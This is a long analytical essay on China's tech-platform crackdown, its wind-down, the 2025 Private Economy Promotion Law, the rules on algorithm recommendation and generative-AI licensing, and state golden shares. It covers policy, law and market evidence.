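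Khoo and colleagues applied this to Alibaba. When SAMR announced its investigation, the cumulative abnormal return was between −8.6% and −18.2% in Hong Kong and between −8.3% and −13.9% in New York. Fines usually push a company's shares down, but when SAMR announced the record fine, Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York. Khoo and colleagues argue that investors had expected worse because Chinese law gives them so little idea of what a penalty might be. JD.com's shares fell on the same news, perhaps because investors expected regulators to turn to Alibaba's competitors next.

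The fine was only 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost over the two announcements and 1.8% of its loss over the whole investigation, which implies losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. Comparable studies found that fines made up 16% of the loss in Europe and 13% in the United States. Most of Alibaba's loss therefore came from the investigation and uncertainty about what would follow, so officials can do great damage to a company with a small fine or none.

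The estimates for the whole investigation are less convincing. Khoo and colleagues put Alibaba's decline at 17% to 25% and JD.com's at 17% to 20%. JD.com was the complainant and was not under investigation for exclusive dealing, so most of the decline probably came from something that affected both companies, such as fear of the wider campaign or of American rules that might delist Chinese companies. They also built a "synthetic Alibaba", a weighted mix of similar companies, and found that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7% to 9%. That comparison works only if nothing else set Alibaba apart from the mix during those years.

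Even over short periods, event studies cannot separate the effect of the antitrust investigation on Alibaba's share price from the effect of regulators' action against Ant. SAMR announced the Alibaba investigation on 24 December 2020, and regulators summoned Ant, of which Alibaba owned about a third, two days later. TIME's *China's Tech Crackdown Drives $200 Billion Selloff* (2020) describes two days of heavy selling across the largest technology companies, as investors feared that scrutiny would spread beyond Ma's companies.

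Huang, Yin and colleagues, in *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, studied a longer period, 2010 to 2022, and included American platforms. They also found that the launch of an investigation in China significantly lowered the investigated company's value. *Analysing the Impact of China's Crackdown on Stock Market Performance* covers Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Pinduoduo, JD.com and NetEase. Its regression uses a variable that switches on in November 2020 and finds a significant negative effect for low-, medium- and high-growth companies alike. But each group has only about two companies, and the variable also picks up everything else that happened after November 2020, including the lockdowns of 2022.

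South China Morning Post's *The swan song march?* compares the bonds and shares of seven platforms around four dates in 2021 and finds that the bonds held up better on average. Because bondholders only need a company to survive and pay its debts, the gap suggests that investors expected slower growth and lower profits but did not expect the state to destroy the companies.

The campaign was also supposed to help smaller companies by restraining the giants. Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, tested this using the antitrust guidelines for platforms that the government issued in February 2021. They used a difference-in-differences design:

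effect = (platform markets after − before) − (other markets after − before)

Subtracting the change in other markets removes whatever affected all start-ups equally, such as the pandemic. Both the earlier version and the published one, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, report that less venture capital went into the platform markets after the guidelines and that fewer start-ups entered them. The published version also warns governments about unintended consequences.

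Their design cannot isolate the guidelines from the rest of the campaign. Within six months of the guidelines, officials also investigated Didi, rewrote the rules on foreign listings and banned for-profit tutoring. Each of these could have frightened platform investors more than the guidelines did. The comparison markets were changing too. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* finds that state venture capital has grown faster than private since 2014 and favours manufacturing. If state money was already moving into manufacturing, platform markets would have fallen behind the comparison markets in 2021 even without the guidelines.

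Alibaba and Tencent were among the biggest investors in Chinese start-ups, and between them held stakes in most of those worth over $1 billion. Part of the fall in investment may have come from these two companies investing less. That could even have helped founders who wanted to compete with Alibaba, so the fall in total investment is weak evidence of whether competition suffered. None of these studies measures what merchants, drivers or parents gained.

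### Why the Party-state did it

The simplest explanation is that the regulators were right about the risks. China had just been through a crisis in unsupervised online lending. Peer-to-peer lending sites, which match savers with borrowers, grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, and one of them, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that cost over 900,000 people nearly 50 billion yuan. Protests broke out in 34 cities. Ant was far bigger, and almost all of the money at risk belonged to banks. One person in the investment industry told AVCJ, a magazine on Asian private equity, that Ant's main business was lending, so officials should regulate it like a bank. The last-minute halt also protected investors, who would otherwise have paid a technology company's price for a company about to face a bank's rules. The antitrust complaints were also genuine, and American and European authorities were pursuing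 platforms at the same time.

Concern about lending risk explains what regulators demanded of Ant, since the central bank had been working on those demands for two years before Ma spoke. It explains the timing much less well. The securities regulator had approved the listing with a prospectus that stated who funded the loans, and the State Council's work report of May 2020 still called for a tolerant approach to platforms. Lending risk also doesn't explain the campaign's rules on homework and video games.

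Zhang argues that the regulators were catching up. She sums up the Chinese system as HAPPY, which stands for a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that has to "yelp" to be heard. In her account, leaders who want growth signal tolerance, so officials avoid trouble and pass little bad news upwards. Problems build up until a crisis reaches the top. The leaders then demand action, and every agency overdoes it to prove its loyalty and expand its own authority. She says the financial regulators stopped holding back after Ma's speech and took their case to the leadership.

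The agencies did behave this way. The central bank proposed breaking up payment companies, although the Anti-Monopoly Law gave no legal basis for breakups and only SAMR could enforce that law. SAMR's antitrust bureau rose in rank and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150. Zhang develops the argument further in her book *High Wire*, which she discussed in an interview with The Wire China.

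But her account explains how the campaign went better than why it began when it did, because almost any sequence of neglect and overreaction would fit it. The political economist Lizhi Liu also disputes the idea that the lax years were a failure of information. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, she calls them "strategic nonregulation", meaning that the government chose to leave the platforms alone. If she is right, the leaders changed their minds in 2020, and their reasons still need explaining.

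Data security explains the Didi case best. American regulators were demanding the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, and Chinese officials feared that sensitive data would be handed over with them. Didi held detailed records of where people travelled, and it listed in New York after the CAC had advised it to wait. The other two companies under review had also just listed in America. None of this applies to Ant, which had chosen Shanghai and Hong Kong, or to Alibaba, which had been on the New York exchange since 2014 without similar trouble.

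Officials also wanted to be seen helping ordinary people. The Edge Singapore attributes the campaign to "common prosperity", Xi's programme for reducing inequality, which fits the tutoring ban and the pressure on delivery companies to treat drivers better. In 2021 Tencent promised about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects, and Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, pledged shares worth $2.27 billion. This motive does not explain the halting of Ant's listing well, because many small Chinese investors had hoped to profit from it.

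The remaining explanation is that the Party feared the companies as rival powers. A book excerpt in ProMarket presents the Ant case as a demand for political loyalty, alongside the case of Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who got 18 years in prison for corruption after calling Xi a clown. Marco Colino, in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China's Platform Economy*, points out that the Party itself announced the antitrust drive as a way to prevent the disorderly expansion of capital, a phrase that doesn't fit well with a concern for consumers. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that investigators had found well-connected families among Ant's hidden investors, so the leadership may have been more worried about other politicians getting rich than about Ma.

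The Party did not punish the most powerful companies hardest, which suggests that fear of their power was not its main motive. Tencent owns WeChat, which reaches almost everyone in China, and could do more than any other company to spread a message the Party disliked. Yet it faced only small antitrust penalties and the general freeze on games, while tutoring companies with no political weight lost almost everything. Platforms also continued to win concessions from regulators during the campaign. SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines would have let it skip defining the market in difficult cases and treat a company's data as something competitors might need access to, but SAMR removed both provisions from the final text of February 2021.

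The evidence better fits the view that the Party punished open disobedience, whatever the company's size. Jack Ma attacked the regulators in public and Didi ignored the CAC's advice, while Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, kept quiet. Meituan is a harder case. Its founder, Wang Xing, posted an old poem about an emperor who burned books, which investors took as a criticism of Xi, and the share price fell sharply. But he posted it in May 2021, after SAMR had opened its investigation in April.

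## The return of the entrepreneurs after the campaign

Jack Ma and Wang Xing were both back in official favour by February 2025, when they heard Xi Jinping speak in the Great Hall of the People. The Party had restored its favour but kept the power to withdraw it. Legal protection is stronger, because a firm that has it can still win in court after officials change their minds. Official favour towards entrepreneurs has grown since 2022, and a law in force since May 2025 promises them protection.

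### How officials wound the campaign down

On 29 April 2022, with Shanghai in lockdown, the Politburo called for an end to the rectification of platform companies and a return to ordinary supervision. The CAC still fined Didi three months later. In December the leadership's annual economic conference promised to support platforms in creating jobs and competing abroad. In July 2023, a week after the fine that closed the Ant case, the Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions on growing the private economy, *中共中央 国务院关于促进民营经济发展壮大的意见* (2023). The two bodies promised private firms the same treatment as state firms and told local governments to stop using registrations and certificates as hidden barriers to entry.

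Ma returned just as gradually. He spent much of 2022 abroad and reappeared in March 2023 at a school in Hangzhou. He did not appear with the leadership until almost two years later, and Caixin's *President Xi Meets With Jack Ma and Other Tycoons* (2025) still described him as largely absent from public life since late 2020.

### The symposium of 17 February 2025

Four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended the meeting, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, counted 31 invited entrepreneurs. Six of them spoke: Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, Lei Jun of Xiaomi, and Liu Yonghao of New Hope, which makes animal feed. Jack Ma, Tencent's Ma Huateng and Meituan's Wang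 Xing were in the audience.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended, four weeks after his company released R1. He did not speak, but state television showed him, and its English-language channel CGTN (2025) called DeepSeek the "latest rising AI star". RIETI interpreted his invitation as a sign that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy.

Robin Li of the search company Baidu was not seen at Xi's meeting with business leaders, and Richard Liu of JD.com was also absent, according to Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders*. Nobody from ByteDance attended, according to a Reuters report that Nukta published as *China's Xi holds rare meet with business leaders amid US tech rivalry*. Baidu's shares fell 7%, wiping out $2.4 billion in market value, and JD.com's fell 3.6% (Caixin, 2025). WeChat had just begun testing DeepSeek's model for search, which may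 also have hurt Baidu's shares that day. JD.com had no such problem, so its fall suggests that investors consider an invitation from Xi financially valuable.

Xi told the entrepreneurs that the Party's basic policies on private business "cannot be changed, and they will not be changed". He called their difficulties local, temporary and solvable. He told governments and state companies to pay what they owed private firms, and promised action against arbitrary fines and against police who seize assets in other regions for profit.

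The Party journal *Qiushi* printed most of the speech six months later. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translates sterner passages, in which Xi stressed that the state protects only lawful interests and grants no "extralegal favours", and told entrepreneurs to be grateful for the Party's policies. Xinhua's English summary in February had left out the call for gratitude. The word "lawful" considerably weakens the promise of protection, because officials can change what the law allows, as they set out to do with Ant's lending the day before they halted its listing.

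### What the Private Economy Promotion Law gives a firm

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Private Economy Promotion Law (*中华人民共和国民营经济促进法*, 2025) on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. The law gives private firms equal legal status with state firms and lets them enter any business not on a national list of restricted sectors. Article 58 forbids any organisation or individual to infringe the personal, property or management rights of firms and the people who run them.

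| Article | What a firm can rely on | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | New rules do not apply to past conduct, and officials leave firms time to adjust | Officials decide how much time is necessary |
| 61 | Nobody may impose a fine without a legal basis; the state pays for property it takes | Article 61 covers property, not the profits a firm loses when policy changes |
| 63 | Police and prosecutors may not turn a business dispute into a crime, and must drop weak cases | Police can hold a suspect while they look for evidence |
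| 70 | Local governments keep their promises and contracts, or pay for the loss | The central government is not included |

The law also gives firms political duties. Article 5 requires companies and the people who run them to support the Party's leadership, and Article 35 requires companies to centre their work on the state's overall goals. Article 43 forbids them to harm national security or national interests through their business abroad, a ban broad enough to cover a founder who sells an AI company to a foreign buyer. The law sets no specific penalty for disloyalty, but regulators can impose many penalties under other laws.

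If a city regulator fines a software company without any legal basis, the company can ask a higher authority to review the fine, or sue, under Article 65 of the Private Economy Promotion Law. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School notes in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025) that Article 61 repeats the wording of an existing ground for suing a government agency, so the company would have a clear case. If officials had unlawfully frozen its assets, Article 72 would also entitle it to compensation and expose those officials to discipline.

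A company cannot bring an administrative case against the Party, because Chinese courts hear such cases only against government agencies. The courts also do not hear direct challenges to orders that apply to everyone. The 2021 tutoring ban was both a Party order and a general one, so a tutoring company would have no case. It would probably get no compensation either, because, as Horsley reads the law, the state owes compensation for a policy change only if it had made a specific commitment to that company. China has promised foreign investors more in over 150 investment treaties, which cover indirect expropriation, meaning government measures that destroy an investment's value without seizing it.

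Horsley thinks the law contains little that is new. She points out that a February 2025 draft would have required governments to report regularly to the legislature on how they treated private firms, and that lawmakers dropped the requirement without explanation. Firms rarely sue their regulators, because they have to deal with them again.

Chinese legal scholars have made a stronger case for the law. Wang Liming's *《民營經濟促進法》* (2025) describes it as the basic law of equal protection for private business and says it gives officials and judges rules to follow where they previously had policy statements. Xu's *A Great Leap Forward* (2025) goes further and calls it a structural reform. Analysts quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP said the clauses on officials' personal responsibility gave the law "teeth". These arguments are convincing about local officials, who are responsible for most arbitrary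 fines and seizures. Shanghai Municipality (2026) has since issued its own detailed regulations under the law. But Caixin (2025) found enforcement still in doubt three months after the law took effect, and The Diplomat (2025) reported that local governments short of money kept breaking contracts with private firms.

### The commitment problem

A ruler who is free to punish cannot easily promise not to. Economists call this a commitment problem. It matters most for investments that a founder cannot take back, such as a data centre. He will build one if

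(1 − r) × V + r × S > I

where I is the cost, V is what the data centre is worth if officials leave him alone, S is what he can rescue if they do not, and r is the chance that they punish him even though he has obeyed. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs 10 billion yuan, would be worth 12 billion, and would leave him 2 billion after a crackdown. He builds only if r is below 0.2. At a V of 20 billion he would accept an r of up to about 0.55, so fear of officials kills off the modest projects first.

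Before an entrepreneur invests, officials want him to believe that they will not punish him. Once he has invested, they can punish him without losing that investment. He knows this, so their promise alone does little to reassure him.

Rulers can make their promises credible by giving someone else the power to enforce them. The usual example is England after 1688, where Parliament gained enough control over the Crown's finances that lenders trusted the Crown with far more money. The Party has ruled this out by keeping the courts under its supervision. Its promises therefore depend on its reputation, since a ruler who breaks a promise will find it harder to attract new investment.

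The Party's reputation on this point is poor. On 1 November 2018, Xi held a similar symposium with more than 50 private entrepreneurs and told them that the basic economic system would not and could not change. Two years later, officials halted Ant's listing. The leadership can fairly reply that it broke no promise, because private business kept its place in the constitution, but a promise to keep private companies in general does not protect any particular company.

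The leadership can make more credible promises about local officials' conduct than about its own, because it can punish them. Much of the law deals with local abuses, and Wang Zhenjiang, a vice-minister of justice, acknowledged at a State Council Information Office press conference (国新办, 2025) that officials had not fully carried out earlier policies. The 2020 campaign, however, came from the central leadership.

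### Investment, listings and arrests since 2025

If entrepreneurs believed the promises, they should be investing more. But private fixed investment fell by 0.1% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, according to official statistics. Much of the drop came from the collapse in property, and investment outside property fell by less than 2%. These figures show no sign of a recovery in confidence, but they do not prove that entrepreneurs distrust the government, because weak demand could explain the decline outside property.

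Large technology companies behaved differently. A week after Xi's symposium, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. Companies raised more than HK$280 billion through new listings in Hong Kong in 2025, over three times the 2024 total, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed there in January 2026. Political reassurance may have helped, but excitement about AI would have raised both figures anyway. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* dates the rally in Chinese shares to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, before the symposium took place. Listings also need regulators' approval, so they are better evidence of what officials allow than of what founders believe.

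The founders of Manus moved their core staff to Singapore within months of the law taking effect, so it was evidently not enough to keep them in China.

Arrests of businesspeople have continued too. By 1 August 2026 prosecutors had approved the arrest of Guo Henghua, who controls the listed company Huaheng Biotechnology, on suspicion of illegally taking deposits, according to Fan (2026), in *62岁知名企业家被批捕*. That may be an ordinary criminal case. Two other detentions are more troubling, because both men had accused officials of abusing their power:

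- Nian Yong'an, a jeweller in Luoyang, was on trial for fraud over a lending platform that the local government had helped to fund. He told the court that police officials had demanded benefits from him. The court suspended the trial and the supervisory commission took him into custody, according to China Digital Times' *洛阳“珠宝大王”年永安* (2026).
- Police in Chengdu detained the journalist Liu Hu in February 2026, days after he published a claim that a county Party secretary had suppressed private firms, as CNA's *Chinese journalist Liu Hu detained in Sichuan after report scrutinising local officials* reported. They said they suspected him of false accusations and illegal business operations.

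Neither case proves retaliation. The commission investigates bribery, so a man who says officials took benefits from him also draws attention to his own part in it. Still, an entrepreneur who reads about these cases will hesitate to file the complaint that Article 65 allows.

A wrongful arrest can also do lasting harm to a business even when officials admit the mistake. Police in Xincai county, Henan, arrested the farm owners Wang Fei and Liu Sumin in 2023 over a 1 million yuan subsidy, and held him for 485 days and her for 227. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2024. The couple say that with nobody there to run the business, their pigs died and it ended up more than 30 million yuan in debt. They received about 410,000 yuan in compensation. In November 2025, with the new law in force, they applied for a review and lost, according to Red Star News in *媒体评资产上亿夫妇被羁押后企业倒闭 冤案导致产业崩溃* (2026).

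These few cases, among tens of millions of private firms, cannot show whether abuse has become more or less common. None involves a big technology company. Platform founders have more to fear from Beijing than from county police, and the law gives them little protection against Beijing.

### Does Beijing need them, or is it disciplining them?

The optimistic explanation is that Beijing changed course because it needs private AI companies. American export controls had made home-grown technology urgent, and the model that drew worldwide attention came from a company founded by a hedge-fund manager, not from a state laboratory. RIETI notes that five of the six speakers at the symposium represented "hard tech" companies. On this view, the government depends on such people and has good reason to stop frightening them for as long as it competes with America.

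The need for AI only partly explains the entrepreneurs' return. The Politburo called for an end to the rectification in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain why the campaign ended. The slumping economy explains it better, since private firms provide over 80% of urban jobs, according to Xi's own speech. The need for AI better explains why Xi met the entrepreneurs in person in 2025 and invited Liang. Even then, ByteDance and Baidu, which both train large models, were not there.

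An alternative view is that the Party can pardon entrepreneurs because it has kept the power to punish them, and that pardons make its threats more effective. Founders have a reason to give in only if they expect to be safe afterwards. If officials had kept hounding Ma after he surrendered control of Ant, the next founder in trouble would have had little reason to surrender anything. Inviting him to the Great Hall showed other founders that submission is rewarded, and officials gave up no control because he did not get Ant back. Similarly, Didi could register new users again only after it was fined.

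It is hard to test this against the optimistic account, since a government that only wanted growth would have pardoned the same people. A better test is an AI firm that Beijing values but that tries to leave. Manus was one, and the NDRC made Meta give it up, though investors soon backed it again. If the state needed Manus, that need was a reason to hold on to it. Beijing's need for private AI may therefore bring founders more money and more invitations without making them more independent.

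## Control of algorithms and the licence to operate

Nobody from ByteDance attended the February 2025 meeting in the Great Hall, although its founder, Zhang Yiming, had publicly submitted to regulators in 2018 after they closed one of his apps. He promised, among other things, that his software would promote official values. Chinese law now requires the same of services that recommend content, and sets a stricter requirement for chatbots.

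### The joke app

Neihan Duanzi ("subtle jokes") was ByteDance's first product. Its users posted funny videos, pictures and sketches, and the app highlighted the wittiest replies, according to China Change's *‘Beep. Beep Beep’* (2018). Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018) reported 17 million users. Yicai Global's *Bytedance's Reboot of Banned Jokes App Brings in 700,000 Users* gives a peak of 200 million, which may include everyone who ever signed up.

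Users called one another "joke friends". In *China's banned humor app built a huge community online (and offline)*, Shen describes regular in-person meetings and car stickers sold online. Users also honked and recited a call-and-response rhyme to recognise one another.

Regulators targeted ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, first. On 29 March 2018 state television criticised its advertisements, and on 4 April the broadcasting regulator ordered it to make corrections. On 9 April officials demanded that downloads of four news apps, run by ByteDance, Tencent and others, be halted, as Bloomberg's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018) reported. The next day the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close another app, Neihan Duanzi. In a notice quoted by China Digital Times, it wrote that the app's vulgar content had "caused strong dislike among internet users".

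The complaint had some basis. *Neihan duanzi shuttered for vulgarity* (Denton, 2018) reports that the app had turned towards live streams two years earlier, that some videos were close to pornography, and that older users disliked the change. But vulgarity does not explain why the regulator closed this app when it only told ByteDance to clean up the others. Officials may also have disliked that millions of people could recognise each other in the street and gather without permission, though none gave that reason.

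The users' reaction would have strengthened this fear. *Protests Erupt Around China Over Closure of Popular Humor App*, from the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, describes a banner in Henan, motorists sounding their horns in Hunan, and rows of cars stopped on a highway in Jiangsu. The broadcaster also saw footage of people singing outside the regulator's office late on 11 April, according to CCAS's *Protests at Shutting Down of Video App*. Journalists cited in Denton's *Neihan duanzi shuttered for vulgarity (1,2)* (2018) warned at the time that some of the videos might be older than the closure. Global Voices' *No Laughing Matter* (2018) reproduces a mock obituary that users wrote in the style of the Party's own, mourning a "loyal" fighter for short video. Censors removed most of the videos, and the app stayed shut. Its users' loyalty did not protect ByteDance in the way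 that Culpepper and Thelen say it protects popular platforms in democracies.

### What Zhang promised

Zhang posted his apology at about four in the morning on 11 April. China Media Project, which translated it, treats it as a *jiantao*, the written self-criticism that people in Mao's China made to those in power. Zhang wrote that he had not slept. He blamed himself for putting growth first, for relying too much on technology, and for his company's weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", a slogan of Xi's about political loyalty. He promised to:

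- strengthen Party-building and teach all employees the slogan and official values;
- give more distribution to "authoritative media", meaning media that the Party controls;
- make an editor-in-chief responsible for content and correct the failings of the algorithm;
- raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

*Why China Cracked Down on the Social-Media Giant Bytedance* (Fan, 2018) also reports a blacklist of banned users and better screening technology. The same day, Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, switched off live streams and comments for what it called a system upgrade, according to The China Project's *Bytedance*.

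The letter is weak evidence of what Zhang believed, since regulators had just cut off downloads of his main app. It is better evidence of the regulators' leverage, because ByteDance had been doing something else and had a commercial reason to continue. In 2017, investors asked Zhang why Toutiao carried so much gossip and so many crude jokes. According to unnamed people at the meeting cited by Meng and Dai, he answered that in every internal test views dropped steeply when the app offered science or international news. ByteDance later returned to jokes, though cautiously, according to Yicai Global. The same team built a new app, Pipixia, which drew 700,000 users in its first month.

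### How an algorithm can have values

A recommendation algorithm chooses what each person sees next. In outline, it works like this:

1. The software labels every video by subject, maker, length and so on.
2. It builds a profile of each user from what that person watches, skips, likes and shares.
3. It picks out a few hundred videos that might suit the user.
4. It predicts how the user will react to each one and turns the predictions into a score.
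5. It shows the videos with the highest scores, records what the user does, and updates the profile.

The company's values are in the fourth step, because somebody has to decide how much each reaction counts. A simple score might be

score = chance of watching to the end + 5 × chance of sharing + bonus

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user has a 60% chance of finishing a joke video and a 10% chance of sharing it. Its score is 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.1. A clip from state television has a 20% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of being shared, so it scores 0.3 and the user never sees it. If the company adds a bonus of 1 to everything from official media, the clip scores 1.3 and appears first, although the user is a third as likely to finish it.

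The company can also delete a label, so that the software no longer records that a user likes crude jokes. It can remove a video before the software scores it, or let an editor choose the top videos by hand. Each of these changes reduces viewing time somewhat, so Zhang's investors had reason to care. Users seldom notice because they don't see the videos that were left out.

### From one punishment to standing rules

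The CAC, together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and SAMR, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates them. Several articles of the rules closely resemble what Zhang had offered.

| What Zhang promised in 2018 | What the 2022 rules require of every provider |
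|---|---|
| Build correct values into products | Article 6: uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" |
| Give official media more distribution | Article 11: show content that fits mainstream values on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-ups |
| Correct the algorithm with human staff | Articles 7 and 11: employ specialised staff and provide for manual intervention |
| Control vulgar and harmful content | Article 10: do not use unlawful or harmful keywords as labels for a user's interests |

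The resemblance does not prove that the joke app led to the rules. The CAC wrote them during the platform campaign, and much of the text deals with ordinary consumer and labour problems. The rules let users switch off personal recommendations, forbid shops to use customers' habits to charge unfair prices, and require delivery platforms to protect their workers' pay and rest. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate hot-search lists to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists to promote official values, so the ban does not limit the Party's own influence.

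Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the CAC. Within ten working days of launch, the provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it will publish. If the papers are complete, the CAC must issue a filing number within 30 working days. Providers do not have to include the source code in the filing, but officials can demand data and technical help when they inspect a service.

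Officials first warn or publicly criticise a company that fails to file, and order it to correct the failure by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend its posting of new material and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A large platform would hardly notice the fine, but the suspension would hurt a news or video app within a day. The rules leave breaches of official values to other laws.

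### The licence for a public chatbot

Regulators cannot control a chatbot's answers just by deciding who may post, because the chatbot writes them itself. Seven government bodies led by the CAC published interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, three months after the first draft. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can shape opinion or mobilise people, as the law firm Han Kun explained that August. In practice, companies now need approval before launch. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies entering the market, describes two procedures. A company that trains, adapts or hosts its own model needs a full national filing, while an app that only calls a filed model registers with the local CAC office.

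A national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), gives the details of the assessment. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support filing.

| What the developer prepares | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Training data | No source where over 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000, updated weekly |
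| Test questions | 2,000, covering 31 risks, updated monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 |
| Result | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |

The first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. It also covers terrorism and pornography. The other groups include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets, which regulators in many countries would recognise.

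The test is harder to pass than it looks from the numbers, for two reasons. The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so the developer has to change the model itself. The developer also cannot pass by having it refuse everything political, because the model must give acceptable answers to test questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

The developer runs these tests first. Regulators and outside evaluators can then use the same methods, which include checking at least 4,000 training items by hand for each type of data. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard. CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

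Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite an earlier report that the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. This is far more than the standard requires. The CAC may have relaxed its demands since 2024, or it may still require more than the standard's minimums.

The register has still grown quickly. The CAC had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026 it had filed 1,245, and another 955 apps had been registered locally, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). These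 are counts of services, not of models or companies, but they suggest that officials use the licence more to set conditions than to keep developers out.

An unregistered service first loses its distributors. In July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT and told the developers that they lacked the required permits, according to Han Kun. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign that first targeted unfiled models. In Shanghai, platforms under the CAC's direction had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline by June, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, though not necessarily all because they lacked a filing.

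Even Apple had to wait until 8 July 2026 for the CAC to register its AI service for iPhones, together with services from Huawei, Samsung and others, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Tablets and laptops needed a further registration, announced in November. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple trained a model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. The renewed Chinese permits for Apple's newer iPhones list three filed models, two of them Alibaba's, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026).

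### What it does to the answers

Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which a developer can filter content. It can remove material before training so that the model never learns it, train the finished model to refuse or to answer in a certain way, or check questions and answers while the service is running. Filtering before training has the deepest effect and costs the most, while checking questions and answers is cheap but superficial. Drawing on several studies and press reports, they conclude that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot systematically refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and repeat the Party's positions on Taiwan.

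Not all of this censorship comes from the licence. Studies also found that Western models give censored answers when people ask in simplified Chinese, because so much of the Chinese text they were trained on had already been censored. A fair test therefore puts the same questions, in the same language, to Chinese and foreign models. Refusals that the foreign models share probably come from the data, and the rest are a better measure of what the developer did. Even then, counting refusals misses fluent, slanted answers. Unlike a refusal, such an answer may leave the user unaware that anything is missing, and the standard's compulsory questions push developers towards answers of this kind.

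### Where the licence stops

The licence covers services to the public in mainland China. According to Sabio, companies that use a model internally and laboratories doing research generally don't need to file. Officials who rely on the register would therefore not learn what a developer's strongest unreleased model can do.

The CAC also cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published. A Chinese company that offers the downloaded model to the public has to file it, but a foreign user does not. Ball and Hackemann note that refusals added after training can be trained away. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. Material that the developer removed before training is much harder to restore. Beijing has since begun to look at the releases themselves. It proposed export limits on some models in October 2026, and a state-media account reported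 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed procedures for open-sourcing, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

The threat of losing the licence is also stronger against some firms than others. ByteDance, with its huge Chinese audience, would lose a great deal if the CAC withdrew Doubao's filing. A developer that earns most of its money from customers abroad would lose much less, so officials need other ways to keep control of it.

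## Golden shares and state investment funds

The state can also gain a say in a company by buying a small part of it. Since 2020, state bodies have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Alibaba, all of which carry news or video. The state has invested far larger sums in AI, but nearly all of its investment in DeepSeek came without voting rights.

### What a golden share is

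A golden share, which Chinese officials call a "special management share", is a small shareholding with special rights written into the company's articles of association. An ordinary owner of 1% gets 1% of the profits and votes, so the other shareholders can easily outvote them. The holder of a golden share may also have a board seat or a veto, however small its stake. Majority owners don't need these rights because they can outvote everyone else. They can also replace the management, which the holder of a golden share usually cannot do.

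European governments began using golden shares in the 1980s so they could sell state companies but still block unwelcome buyers. Britain obtained a new one in April 2025, when the Czech company EP Group bought Royal Mail, and can use it to veto moving Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residence, according to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). Yin Ranran, a competition lawyer, told the magazine that such rights also give regulators sensitive information.

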